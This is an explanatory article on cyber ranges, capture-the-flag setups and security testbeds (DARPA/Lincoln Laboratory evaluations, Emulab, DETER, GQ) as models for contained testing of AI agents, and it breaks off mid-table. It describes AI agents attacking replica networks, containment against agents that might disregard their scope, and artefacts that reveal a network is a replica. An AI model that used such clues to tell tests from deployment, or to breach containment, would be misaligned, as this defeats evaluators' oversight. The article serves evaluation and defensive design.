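# Cyber ranges and capture-the-flag infrastructure as models for realistic but contained testing of AI agents

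## What a cyber range is and how an exercise runs

A cyber range is a controlled replica of a computer network in which people or programs can attack and defend without doing real damage. The name comes from the shooting range, as Davis and Magrath explain in *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (2013), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Armed forces and universities train people on ranges, and researchers and equipment buyers use them to test security products. Since the mid-2020s, testers have also put AI agents into ranges. An agent here is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using tools.

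Davis and Magrath give two reasons for keeping such practice off a working network. An attack could break services that people depend on, and nobody controls the network fully enough to repeat a test under the same conditions. A separate network removes both problems but costs money, so the older ones were small and much simpler than the networks they represented. Davis and Magrath call the real-world relevance of results from these networks "questionable".

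### Ranges, testbeds, contests and simulators

"Cyber range" is a loose term. In *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds*, a review of 100 papers, Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos (2019) note that some authors use it for a purely virtual environment while others include physical equipment, and that it can refer to a university laboratory or a classified exercise environment. It helps to distinguish a cyber range from a simulator, a testbed and a capture-the-flag contest.

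A pure software simulator models how computers behave instead of running working copies of them. Davis and Magrath describe one that the Rochester Institute of Technology developed in 2007 with the ARENA simulation software. An attack in it consists of a type, a target and values for features such as efficiency, skill and stealth. The simulator uses these to work out which alerts an intrusion detection system would raise, and mixes in false alarms. It produces no network packets. One physical machine can hold a very large simulated network, which makes the method inexpensive, but an attacker in a simulator can make only the moves that its programmers included.

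A testbed is shared research hardware on which experimenters configure their own temporary networks. One group may build a network to study how a worm spreads, and the next may connect the same machines differently to study internet routing. A range, by contrast, usually imitates a particular organisation and often includes opponents and referees, though someone can set up a range on a testbed.

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), an attacker proves success by retrieving a secret string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual CTF challenge as a handful of small Linux systems on a flat network, where every machine can see every other. AISI began to build ranges that instead represent a specific kind of real system. These ranges have internal boundaries and defensive monitoring,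 and they measure effects beyond finding a flag.

Defence researchers have a scale for how much of such an environment is real. Simulated users operate simulated systems at the "constructive" end, and real people operate real equipment at the "live" end, which Davis and Magrath describe as costly and hard to repeat but very realistic. Most ranges lie in the "virtual" middle, where genuine operating systems and applications run on imitation hardware, an approach many authors call emulation. Yamin and colleagues found it widely used throughout the literature from 2002 to 2018. From 2016 they also found many hybrids, which add physical devices such as industrial controllers that software imitates poorly. A CTF challenge has no fixed place on this scale. Its individual hosts may be as real as those in a range, since the vulnerable server runs genuine software, but it leaves out the organisation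 that would surround that server.

Some projects use both simulation and more realistic environments. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Cyberwheel, in which defensive agents train in a simulator and are then evaluated on virtual machines with the same network configuration. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) argues that a range with authentic software takes more resources and work to set up than pure simulation, but leaves a much smaller gap between test and deployment. Some gap remains because results from environments like Cyberwheel still depend on the particular scenario and on assumptions about the detectors.

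### What a range consists of

Cyber ranges are usually built from virtual machines, which are whole computers that exist as software. *Virtual Machine (VM)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines one as a complete stack of virtual hardware, operating system and applications. A program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and controls their access to its hardware. Staff can save a copy of a virtual machine's state, called a snapshot, and return to it later.

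A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It holds a program and the files the program needs, but uses the core of the host machine's operating system. Containers start quickly and suit CTF challenges well. Ghanem explains that AISI chose virtual machines for its ranges because containers made it hard to include Windows and other non-Linux systems, or to monitor the network as a real company would.

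Yamin and colleagues drew up a general plan of a range from the designs in the 100 papers they reviewed. Its centre is the runtime environment, which consists of the machines that one side attacks and the other defends, together with generators that fill the network with ordinary traffic and user activity. The scenario covers the layout of the network and the storyline of the exercise, usually in a file that software can read and deploy. Monitoring gathers logs from many sources and converts them to a common format. Scoring uses those logs, or the flags that participants submit, to judge performance. Management assigns roles to people, allocates memory, processors and disk space to machines, and allows several exercises to run at once. Scenarios appear in 94 of the papers and monitoring in 86, but only 26 give details of scoring.

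### One exercise on a network of 20 hosts

Tarnbeck, a fictional haulage company, has 20 hosts, a host being any computer with an address on the network. That is close to the size of the ranges in which testers now place AI agents. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 hosts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) spreads 156 internal hosts over eight ranges.

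Tarnbeck's network has four segments. A segment is a part of a network that a firewall or router separates from the rest, so that traffic crosses only where the rules allow it.

| Segment | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Public-facing (3) | Web server, mail gateway, remote-access gateway |
| Office (9) | Nine Windows workstations |
| Servers (5) | Domain controller, file server, backup server, internal wiki, customer database |
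| Development (3) | Code repository, build server, one developer's workstation |

The domain controller checks the password and permissions of every employee on a Windows network, so anyone who takes it over controls nearly everything else. Office workstations can reach the domain controller, the file server, the backup server and the wiki. The firewall blocks them from reaching the customer database and the development segment.

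The white team, the staff who run and referee the exercise, starts work long before anyone attacks. They set the objectives, write the storyline and rules, and plant the weaknesses. At Tarnbeck, they leave a spreadsheet of old passwords on the file server, and one of them still opens the backup server. In larger exercises, a separate green team builds and maintains the machines. Assembling the machines is quick. Yamin and colleagues cite a tool that built a three-segment network for one team in 27 minutes, and four such networks in just under two hours. But preparation and a dry run can take months, while the exercise itself lasts between a few hours and a few days.

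A freshly installed network has no users or traffic, so an attacker's connections would stand out at once. The white team therefore gives the nine office workers accounts, mailboxes and half-finished documents. Generators supply background traffic, and simulated users, which are programs that act like employees, read the mail and open the files. A range may also imitate parts of the outside world. NIST's one-page definition, *Cyber Ranges*, includes replicated web pages and email.

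The red team, the attackers, now needs initial access, which is a foothold on any one machine inside the network. They might send a dispatcher a false invoice that installs a remote-control program. Some exercises skip this step and give the attackers a foothold, as AISI's ranges did when Ghanem described them in early 2025. From the dispatcher's workstation, the red team tries to move to other machines, which is called lateral movement. They spend an afternoon on the wiki, which has no weakness. Liu and colleagues also put invulnerable services into their ranges, because most hosts in a real network offer no obvious way in. The attackers then find the spreadsheet, which gets them into the backup server, where an administrator's credentials are stored. Those credentials get them into the domain controller, and from there they reach the customer database that the firewall had blocked them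 from reaching.

The blue team defends the network. According to NIST's *blue team* entry, it does so over a significant period and under rules that the white team helps to set and monitor. At Tarnbeck, the team watches alerts from its own security software. It might notice a dispatcher's computer logging in to the backup server at three in the morning and disconnect that computer.

Meanwhile, the white team keeps its own record over a separate network. The CRIS Working Group's *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a set of definitions for US Defense Department ranges, distinguishes an event network, which carries the attacks, the defence and the background traffic, from a control network for the referees' commands and an instrumentation network for collecting data. Separating them keeps commands and measurements from disturbing the exercise. One of the lexicon's questions for planners is whether the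 instruments will add artefacts, such as an odd logging program on every Tarnbeck workstation. Artefacts are features that exist only because the environment is artificial, and they can distort a result. The lexicon also bars participants from attacking the range's support tools. For human attackers, such a rule is part of the scope, the stated list of permitted and forbidden systems and methods.

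If Tarnbeck were a CTF, the white team would hide a flag in the customer database and check whether the attackers submitted the right string. Ghanem points out that this makes grading easy but gives little idea of how far a failed attempt got, and that evaluators can add checkpoints. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps of this kind. Tarnbeck's white team might award points for the foothold, the backup server and the domain controller, and further points for copying the customer records to a machine standing in for the attackers' own. The white team would judge the blue team by how soon it noticed the intrusion and how well it kept the company running. Some ranges use an automatic "score bot" to check that each team's services still work.

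After the exercise, the white team restores all 20 machines from their snapshots, so the next red team finds the same unread mail and the same spreadsheet.

### Fidelity and containment

A range needs both fidelity and containment. Fidelity is how closely the range matches a specified aspect of the real system it represents. Containment is the set of measures that keep the effects of an exercise inside the range.

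The words "in a stated respect" are necessary because a range can be accurate in one way and crude in another. In *Dynamic Cybersecurity Training Environments for an Evolving Cyber Workforce*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues consider the hosts, network layout, security software, everyday load and traffic, and attacks separately. How much fidelity each needs depends on the purpose of the training. People learning to spot intrusions from the internet need a range with its firewalls in the right places, but may not need the full number of machines.

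*Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) instead measures fidelity as a single quantity, the average ratio of simulation to emulation in the range. This is easier to calculate but misses a good deal, since twenty real Windows machines with empty disks and no users would get the best possible score. Of the 100 papers that Yamin and colleagues reviewed, only eight evaluated the range itself. Four of those did so quantitatively, but they measured time, such as how long the network took to build, rather than how closely the range resembled a real network.

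The CRIS lexicon calls for isolation that prevents "accidental interactions" with anything outside the range. That wording suits an exercise among people, where the red team has read the scope and has every reason to respect it. If an attacker might misunderstand or disregard the range's limits, the barriers also need to withstand deliberate attempts to cross them.

A range can often be made more realistic without weakening its containment. The white team could fill Tarnbeck's file server with ten years of invoices, duplicate folders and misnamed scans, and the attackers would have to search through it as they would in a real company. This wouldn't open a path out of the range. But it takes skilled labour, which is scarce. Ghanem suspects that good replicas are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems.

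Tarnbeck's build server, the machine that assembles the company's software, is a harder case. In a real company it would download packages from a public software repository on the internet, and so would a faithful copy. But a connection that brings packages in can also carry an attack out. A red team in control of the build server could probe the repository for weaknesses or publish a malicious package there for strangers to install. Allowing only downloads does not fully prevent attacks, because every request contains text that the attacker can choose. If the white team cuts the connection, the build server fails in a way that no working company would tolerate for long. The white team can instead put a copy of the repository inside the range, which keeps the build server working without the outside connection. But the copy holds only the packages that somebody thought to include, and an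 attacker who requests a missing one gets a clue that the network is a replica.

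## Synthetic traffic and the first dispute over realism, 1998 to 2003

In 1998 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding several research groups to develop intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic or a computer's own logs and raise an alert at signs of an attack. The groups had no common test, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US Defense Department research centre, made one. The laboratory built a small network that imitated one at an air force base, attacked it for weeks and gave every group the same recordings. It repeated the exercise in 1999.

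The ordinary traffic in these recordings mattered as much as the attacks. A detector that raises an alert at every packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) would catch every attack, but its false alarms would make it useless. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, the account of the 1998 round by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes a system as almost unusable if it raises hundreds of false alarms a day, because analysts would spend hours dismissing them. To measure false alarms, the laboratory had to generate weeks of innocent activity.

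### An imitation air force base

The laboratory called its fictional base Eyrie. In the 1999 version, most attacks targeted four real computers, which ran Linux, SunOS, Solaris and Windows NT. A router connected them to an imitation internet. A few machines simulated nearly everything else. Their modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let one computer send and receive under many network addresses, so in the recordings the base appeared to have hundreds of computers and the internet thousands. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique from 2000, McHugh inferred from the published host lists that a single Linux PC named Hobbes stood in for all the base's Windows 95, Windows 3.1 and Macintosh machines.

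Scripts simulated the users, including programmers who edited and compiled C code and secretaries who edited documents and sent mail. A statistical profile for each type of user set how often the user ran each command, when they logged in and how long the session lasted. For some of the email, the builders counted words and two-word sequences in about 10,000 real messages, filtered out names and other private details, and generated new text with the same frequencies. The laboratory kept Eyrie off the internet for security reasons, so it used web pages that a program had collected beforehand from thousands of popular sites. Staff did the jobs that were too complex to script, such as upgrading software and adding accounts.

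The 1998 data consisted of seven weeks for training and two for testing, with more than 300 instances of 38 types of attack on Unix machines and the router. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, describe a second round with three weeks of training data, two weeks of test data and more than 200 instances of 58 attack types. This round added attacks on Windows NT, attacks from inside the base and stealthy versions of older attacks. There were five categories:

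- Probes scan a network for machines and weaknesses.
- Denial-of-service attacks crash or overload a machine.
- Remote-to-local attacks give an outsider access to a machine.
- User-to-root attacks turn an ordinary account into an administrator's.
- Data attacks, new in 1999, remove files that the security policy says must stay on the machine.

Attacks were labeled only in the training data. In 1999 each of the eight participating groups returned a list of alerts, each with a time, the victim's address and a score for the system's confidence. An alert counted as a hit if it named the right victim during an attack, usually with 60 seconds' leeway on either side. Lowering the confidence threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. To plot detections against false alarms, the laboratory used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, borrowed from signal detection. Its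 main figures for 1999 are detection rates at no more than 10 false alarms a day. The laboratory scored each system only on the kinds of attack it was meant to detect.

On average, the best systems in each category detected 72% of old attacks that made no attempt at stealth, but only 19% of new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten attack types. Many systems relied on rules for known attacks, and the rules did not extend to variants. Some rules for probes, for example, raised an alert only above a certain speed, so a slow probe could collect much the same information unnoticed. Other systems never examined the protocol that the attack used. The 1998 round had already shown this weakness with new attacks, and DARPA had shifted its research goals towards fixing it.

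### Three ways to make background traffic

One way to fill a test network is to record traffic on a working network and replay it. The recording preserves the oddities of real traffic, including malfunctions that nobody would think to script, but it also contains people's private mail and passwords. Lincoln Laboratory considered recording a real base while staging attacks on it, but rejected the idea because it would expose private information and could disrupt the base's work. It also considered cleaning a recording and inserting attacks afterwards. That would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session, and changing every user name and address. Inserting the attacks could also have left traces in the data.

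Recordings also cannot respond to a detector. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann acknowledge this limit of their own datasets in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. A detector cannot check a suspicion by querying the victim machine, because no machine is there to answer, and if it tries to cut off the attacker, the recorded attack continues.

A second method measures real traffic, builds a statistical model of it and uses the model to generate new traffic. The poster *Realistic Traffic Generation for GENI Experiments* describes a model that reduces a connection to a series of exchanges. For each exchange, it records how many bytes one computer sent, how many the other returned, and the timing. Such a model reproduces the volume and timing of traffic without revealing anyone's email, and researchers can generate as much traffic as they like. But the model doesn't record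 what the messages said, so the generated messages contain only filler and can't be used to test whether a detector finds malicious commands in the text. Models also go out of date. According to *Rapid model parameteration from traffic measurement* (2002), it typically took years to turn a recording into a working model, and traffic changed in the meantime.

In the third method, scripts operate real mail programs or log in to real servers, and the software produces the packets. The computers at both ends also write real log entries, which many detectors need, and they respond if a detector or an attacker does something unexpected. This method takes more machines and more labour. The traffic is also only as varied as the installed software and the scripts, so a thousand hosts running the same Linux kernel will all show that kernel's network behaviour.

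Eyrie relied mainly on real network services but also used the other methods. Its scripted users followed statistical profiles, and much of its web content was copied.

### LARIAT automates the work

Running Eyrie for weeks at a time took a lot of work. Haines and colleagues report that attacks failed and machines crashed for reasons that were hard to predict, and that checking attacks and cleaning up after them was far more complex than they had expected. Their solution was the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed (LARIAT), a package of traffic and attack software that other organisations could run in their own laboratories. *LARIAT* (Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues, 2002) describes the testbed as extending the 1998 and 1999 network to evaluate detectors automatically and in real time.

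To start a run, an operator chose a profile that set the expected number of sessions for each 15-minute period of the day, then scheduled the attacks. LARIAT cleared stuck sessions and processes left from the previous run and sent the profile to its traffic generators, which scripted every session down to the pauses between simulated keystrokes. After each attack, another script searched the attacker's logs and the victim machine for evidence that the attack had worked. A clean-up script for that kind of attack then reversed the changes.

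*LARIAT*, an earlier set of slides by Rossey, Rabek and colleagues (2001), lists 50 attacks and traffic of up to 100 megabits per second. Operators could link attacks into a chain in which each step waited for the ones it depended on. In one example, the attacker scans the network, breaks into a web server and plants a program there to capture passwords. The attacker then uses a stolen account to enter a file server and copies all the stored mail.

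LARIAT's reset was weaker than restoring a snapshot, because a clean-up script reverses only the changes its author anticipated. Isolating LARIAT from the outside world was optional. Operators could let it fetch web content over a live internet connection, and the second organisation to install it connected it to an existing network. The risk was modest as long as every attack was a script of commands the operators had chosen in advance.

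LARIAT made tests with synthetic traffic much easier to run and repeat. But its simulated sessions were similar to those of 1999, so any doubts about how realistic those were also applied to LARIAT.

### McHugh's objection

McHugh's main complaint was that nobody had shown that a detector would raise about as many false alarms on Eyrie's synthetic traffic as on a real network's. The evaluators needed to show this because false alarms come from the background traffic. The builders said that Eyrie's traffic resembled that of real air force bases, and Lippmann and colleagues name three points of similarity for 1999: the overall amount of traffic, the share from each service and the variation over the day. McHugh found no comparison of false alarms in the published record, nor any pilot study.

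There was reason to expect a difference because real networks carry a good deal of what researchers call "crud", legitimate traffic that looks wrong. Faulty software sends sudden storms of packets that look just like a deliberate flood. Some packets arrive in fragments despite carrying a flag that forbids fragmentation. A detector on a real network has to deal with all of this, and as far as McHugh could tell, the builders had not considered including it.

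The volume of traffic also looked low. McHugh measured four days of the 1998 training data and found average rates between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second. One building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected, a detector that raised 10 a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise about 100 a day in that building. The builders themselves attributed the low false alarm rates of 1999 partly to the low volume and steadiness of the traffic, and to the three weeks participants had to tune their systems.

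McHugh also criticised the attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attacks in practice, so an overall detection rate would be a poor measure of performance in the field. Apart from the probes, the attacks hit only a few of the base's apparent hosts. A participant who noticed this in the training data could have reduced a detector's false alarms without improving it, by configuring it to ignore the other hosts, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

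McHugh's answer to whether any of this affected the results was "Perhaps and perhaps not." The critique drew on published descriptions and a brief look at the data, and it did not test a detector on real traffic. McHugh argued that because the experimenters had chosen an artificial environment, they had to show that it had not shaped the outcome.

### How a detector could recognise the replica

Mahoney and Chan (2003) ran the missing experiment in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They had noticed that their own anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and report departures from it, were catching attacks for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Some of these reasons involved a field called time to live.

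Every internet packet carries a time-to-live number between 0 and 255. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero, which stops lost packets from circulating forever. The number on arrival depends on the starting value set by the sender's operating system and on how many routers the packet has crossed, so it does not normally show whether the sender means harm.

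In the 1999 data, seven unrelated attacks had packets with time-to-live values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training traffic. Mahoney and Chan found that hostile packets typically had a value one lower than the background traffic. They attributed this to the layout of the replica network, in which attacks came from different physical machines than ordinary traffic, even when both carried the same network address. The values fit that explanation, because many systems start packets at 255 or 128 and each router subtracts one, so a packet would have a value of 254 or 127 after one router and 253 or 126 after two.

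To test how much such clues could help a detector, Mahoney and Chan wrote one that, in their words, "could not possibly work". During training, it records the values of one byte in the packet that opens each connection. Afterwards, it raises an alert at any new value, at most once a minute. They trained it on a week without attacks and ran it on the two test weeks, in which 177 attacks had left evidence in the traffic recorded inside the base. Using only the time-to-live byte, it detected 24 of these attacks with 4 false alarms, well under the 100 that the 1999 rules allowed.

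They then added real traffic from the main server of a university computer science department, one hour for every hour of synthetic traffic. The same detector now found 5 attacks and raised 43 false alarms. The synthetic background had contained 9 different time-to-live values and the real traffic contained 177, so values that had marked an attack at Eyrie now also appeared in normal traffic.

| Byte examined | Synthetic traffic: attacks detected / false alarms | With real traffic added: attacks detected / false alarms |
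|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 / 2 | 0 / 1 |

One byte of the sender's address was enough to detect 79 attacks, or 45%, while the top four systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base in the attack-free weeks, compared with 24,924 in the university's traffic. At Eyrie, an unfamiliar address was therefore a strong sign of an attack, whereas a public web server receives visitors from unfamiliar addresses all day.

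Other artefacts had other causes. In the synthetic data, the only mail connections that skipped the customary opening greeting were two attacks, whereas about 3% of the university's mail connections skipped it. Another artefact came from imitating smurf, an attack that tricks a network's machines into flooding a victim with replies. McHugh had noted that Eyrie's flat layout made it impossible to run smurf directly. The imitation in the 1999 data contained checksum errors, a sign of damaged packets, which a real smurf attack should not produce.

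More serious detectors benefited too. LERAD, one of Mahoney and Chan's own, learns rules about normal connections. On the synthetic traffic it detected 87 attacks at 100 false alarms, but Mahoney and Chan judged that only 49 of these detections relied on something the attack required. With real traffic added, it detected 30, of which 25 met the same standard. Mahoney and Chan call their criteria somewhat subjective, but the fall from 87 detections to 30 does not depend on them.

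This evidence has limits. The real traffic came from one university server, mostly in 2002, and traffic at an air force base in 1998 may well have been more regular. That would not explain the time-to-live artefact, though, which distinguishes attacks from background traffic within the synthetic data. Mahoney and Chan also did not rerun the systems from the 1999 evaluation, so they showed that a detector could score well by detecting artefacts of the simulation, but not that any of the top-scoring systems had done so. A detector that searched for the text of a known attack would not have benefited from these artefacts, though its measured false alarm rate could still have been too low.

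The artefacts also undermine some results more than others. They made attacks easier to spot, so they cannot explain why the official systems caught so few new attacks. That finding is more reliable than the low false alarm rates, which depend directly on the disputed background traffic.

### The case for a flawed test, and later datasets

The builders had good reason to use synthetic traffic, because they could give the data to anyone, which they could not have done with real mail and passwords. More than 160 sites had downloaded it by the time Haines and colleagues wrote. Mahoney and Chan, who had reason to want an alternative, found that public collections of real traffic left out the contents of messages to protect privacy, which removed much of what their detectors needed.

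The laboratory had also set out only to compare research methods and find their weaknesses, and did not claim to certify products for use. Haines and colleagues wrote that readers should interpret the 1999 results in the context of the particular network, traffic, attacks and scoring. McHugh accepted that the work was the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation and that it allowed a rough comparison of systems. Even Mahoney and Chan wanted to repair the data. They thought the attacks were mostly well simulated, and proposed keeping them while mixing in real background traffic. Each laboratory would then need its own real traffic, which would raise the privacy problems that the synthetic data had avoided.

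A flawed shared test was probably better than none in 1998, when the alternative was a handful of private tests with little background traffic. That argument became weaker once the artefacts were public and researchers kept reporting scores on the same data. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that the data was still widely used ten years later despite its known faults. With their network analysis tool, they easily found the lack of damaged or unusual packets and the uniformity of the hosts, as well as extreme variation over time.

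Newer datasets had modern attacks and protocols but still had problems of this kind. CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains five days of traffic from a purpose-built network with simulated users. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found errors in how its traffic was generated, how packets were grouped into connections, how the connections' features were calculated and how attacks were labelled. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traces, and machine-learning detectors then performed better. Faulty generation was again a problem, but many of the errors were in the processing and the labels, where they could make a detector look worse than it was.

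## Research testbeds and the National Cyber Range, 2000 to 2014

Researchers need live machines to study how a worm spreads through a network, because recorded traffic can't show it. Few research groups had hundreds of computers to spare, and wiring even a small network by hand took hours. The University of Utah's Emulab offered a shared pool of PCs and software that connected them however a researcher asked. Lepreau, who led the work, reported in 2001 that 22 projects had used Emulab, 18 of them external.

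### A network described in a file

*An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (White, Lepreau and colleagues, 2002) reports that Emulab had 168 PCs in Utah and that a sister site in Kentucky had 50. Emulab's builders had also added simulated machines and machines on the live internet. They renamed the enlarged system Netbed, but the software kept the name Emulab in later testbeds.

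A researcher began with a text file that listed the computers, the links between them, and the speed and delay of each link. One example connects a source to a router at 10 megabits per second, and the router to a destination at 1.5 megabits per second with a delay of 20 milliseconds. The file used the language of ns, a network simulator that many researchers already knew, so the same file could run in simulation and on real machines. Emulab then built the network in five steps:

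1. A parser read the file and stored the requested network in a central database.
2. An assignment program chose the physical PCs. The connections between Emulab's switches had limited capacity, so the program tried to put computers that exchanged a lot of traffic on the same switch. Finding the best arrangement of a large network would take too long, so the program made random changes to a trial arrangement and mostly kept the ones that improved it.
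3. The control software divided the switches into virtual local area networks (VLANs). A switch passes packets only between ports in the same VLAN, so the software could change the layout without anyone moving a cable.
4. To imitate a slow or distant link, the software put an extra PC in the middle of it, which delayed or discarded packets as the file specified.
5. Every PC rebooted, with a fresh disk image if it needed one, and fetched its name, addresses and user accounts from the database.

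White and colleagues compared this with doing the work by hand on a network of six computers. A student with considerable Linux experience, who had already learned and rehearsed the task, took 3.25 hours, while Emulab took less than 3 minutes.

Since the file and the database held everything needed to rebuild a network, staff could also take the PCs away from an idle experiment and rebuild its network later on others. Researchers who wanted to keep changes to a disk had to save an image of it first. White and colleagues estimated from a year of logs that, without this sharing, Utah would have needed 1,064 PCs instead of 168.

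Emulab's builders also measured one kind of fidelity, which few range builders did. Five programs played a version of the game DOOM against one another, first over the live internet and then over Emulab's imitation of the same links. The game advanced at a median rate of 29 steps per second on the internet and 28 on Emulab, and at 21 on both when some links were slower. The slower imitation links caused more repeated packets, with a median of 2.8 against 1.7. These results support Emulab's treatment of delay and speed. The test did not cover users, documents or defences, because Emulab supplied bare computers and left the researcher to add any organisation around them.

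### DETER and hostile code

Security researchers wanted to run attacks on such a testbed, but an attack could spread beyond the part of the network where they had placed it. In 2003, the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security funded DETER (cyber-DEfense Technology Experimental Research) for this kind of research. DETER ran the Emulab software on two clusters of PCs, one at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and one at the University of California, Berkeley. *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* (Benzel, Braden and colleagues, 2007) reports that the testbed opened in March 2004 and had roughly 300 PCs three years later.

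DETER contained experiments mainly by having no route from the experimental network to the internet. Firewalls also blocked outgoing packets in case someone plugged a cable into the wrong port. Intrusion detectors monitored the few connections that staff and researchers used to manage the machines. Legitimate traffic on those connections followed a narrow pattern, so the detectors could use strict rules without raising many false alarms.

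DETER staff also reviewed proposed experiments before they ran. Applicants had to describe what would happen if their experiment escaped and explain why they thought so, and staff allowed for the possibility that the applicant might be wrong. A red team from Sandia National Laboratories tested the testbed itself and found several exploitable flaws, some of them in DETER's configuration and its handling of network addresses. The operators changed the configuration at once.

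The control network, which servers used to load disks and researchers used to log in, was another weakness. Researchers had full administrator rights on their PCs, so a program running on one could take the address of any other machine. VLANs separated the experiments on the experimental network, but all experiments shared one control network. Lahey, Braden and Sklower (2008), in *Experiment Isolation in a Secure Cluster Testbed*, point out that a malicious program could use it to scan other experiments or insert code into their disk images during loading. Their solution was a device that gave each experiment its own VLAN on the control network too, and checked that the hardware address on each packet belonged to the experiment that sent it. They thought careless researchers were more likely to cause such trouble than dishonest ones, but they designed the device to guard against both.

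The early experiments on DETER mainly used simulated worms, which imitated the spread of an infection without infecting anything. When an experiment used real malware, staff had to disconnect the whole testbed from the internet and help run the experiment. In *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed*, Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden (2007) proposed a way for researchers to run such experiments remotely.

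Under the plan, a researcher would first build and test the network without malware. A firewall would then isolate the network before the control server switched on the drive that held the malware. From then on, the researcher would work through a remote screen. A program on the firewall would let in keystrokes and mouse movements and let out only screen pixels and cursor updates. The experiment would have its own copies of DETER's control servers, so malware that attacked them would reach only the copies. If something still leaked, a panic button would disconnect the experiment from the rest of the testbed.

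Ostrenga and colleagues sorted malware samples into classes, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Their plan offered full support only for malware that current antivirus scanners could recognise, because researchers need to take logs and traces out of the experiment. Malware can hide in those files, and staff can't scan for it if it has no known signature. Unknown samples would still need a completely isolated room.

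Ostrenga and colleagues report that DETER's isolation had until then failed only when staff changed the testbed's control software, for example to add a feature. This is weak evidence that the isolation would hold against hostile programs, since DETER had run so few, but it shows that maintenance can break containment without any attacker.

### Safety shared between experiment and testbed

Complete isolation makes experiments hard to observe and control, and it rules out research that needs contact with the outside. In *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, Wroclawski, Mirkovic, Faber and Schwab (2008) argue that a testbed must block everything only when its operators can assume nothing about the experiment. If the experiment reliably limits its own behaviour in some way, the testbed can relax some barriers and the combination can still be safe. They call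 the limits on the experiment T1 constraints and those on the testbed T2 constraints.

In one example, a researcher studying how a worm spreads writes it to delete itself if it goes 30 seconds without a "heartbeat" message from a particular machine (the T1 constraint). The testbed blocks the heartbeat from leaving (the T2 constraint), so any copy of the worm that escapes deletes itself. Both constraints are necessary, because an escaped worm would keep running if the heartbeat still reached it, and blocking the heartbeat would not stop an ordinary worm.

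A fast worm could still infect many machines in the thirty seconds before it stops. Wroclawski and colleagues add a second T1 constraint, which allows the worm to send only one message after each heartbeat. An escaped worm could then spread by at most one generation.

The extra rule may spoil the experiment. Slowing the worm is acceptable when studying how it chooses its targets, but not when timing its spread. For the timing study, a researcher could instead restrict the worm to a small range of addresses to which internet routers don't forward traffic. This doesn't slow the worm, but it prevents any large-scale study of how it picks targets. Stating the constraints openly lets researchers see which results each one would invalidate.

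The weak point is whether the experiment will keep its side of the bargain. Wroclawski and colleagues discuss four grounds for relying on a T1 constraint:

- The researcher believes that it holds, from understanding the code or having watched it run. They consider this very weak, and acceptable by itself only when the risk is very low.
- A trusted tool generated the code with the limit built in.
- Someone has checked the code, by reading it or with a verification program.
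- Something outside the code enforces the limit, for example a wrapper that intercepts its requests to the operating system.

An instruction to an AI agent to stay within scope would fall under the first heading unless something outside the agent also enforced it. For DETER, Wroclawski and colleagues planned to monitor the constraints throughout each experiment. If an experiment broke one, the response could range from an email to shutting the experiment down. If one of the testbed's own constraints failed, the whole testbed would stop.

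DETER used a version of this. DeterLab's user guide, *Risky Experiment Support*, explains that researchers first needed permission, then declared on a form whether they were using malware, whether it spread by itself and what outside contact it needed. For outside contact, the software added a "tunnel" machine with a firewall, which the researcher could not administer. It allowed only the addresses, ports and protocols the researcher had listed, so anyone who wanted to reach Google by name had to list all of its addresses. The tunnel logged blocked traffic but not permitted traffic, so it would have kept no record of a permitted connection being misused unless staff added logging. Staff could also add filters for malware.

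### GQ and the choice for each connection

Researchers who study botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled by a criminal, have a harder version of this problem. They didn't write the malware, so they can't build limits into it. It receives no orders and does little worth studying if they cut it off from the internet, but it sends spam and attacks other people's computers if they leave it connected.

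In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a "farm" of deliberately infected machines that they had run for six years, giving the machines restricted internet access rather than full access or none. AI testers face much the same choice when they decide how much of the internet an agent may reach.

All traffic in and out of GQ crossed one gateway. When an infected machine opened a connection, the gateway sent the details to a separate containment server, which chose one of six treatments:

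| Treatment | Effect on the connection |
|---|---|
| Forward | It goes to its destination unchanged |
| Rate-limit | It goes through, but more slowly |
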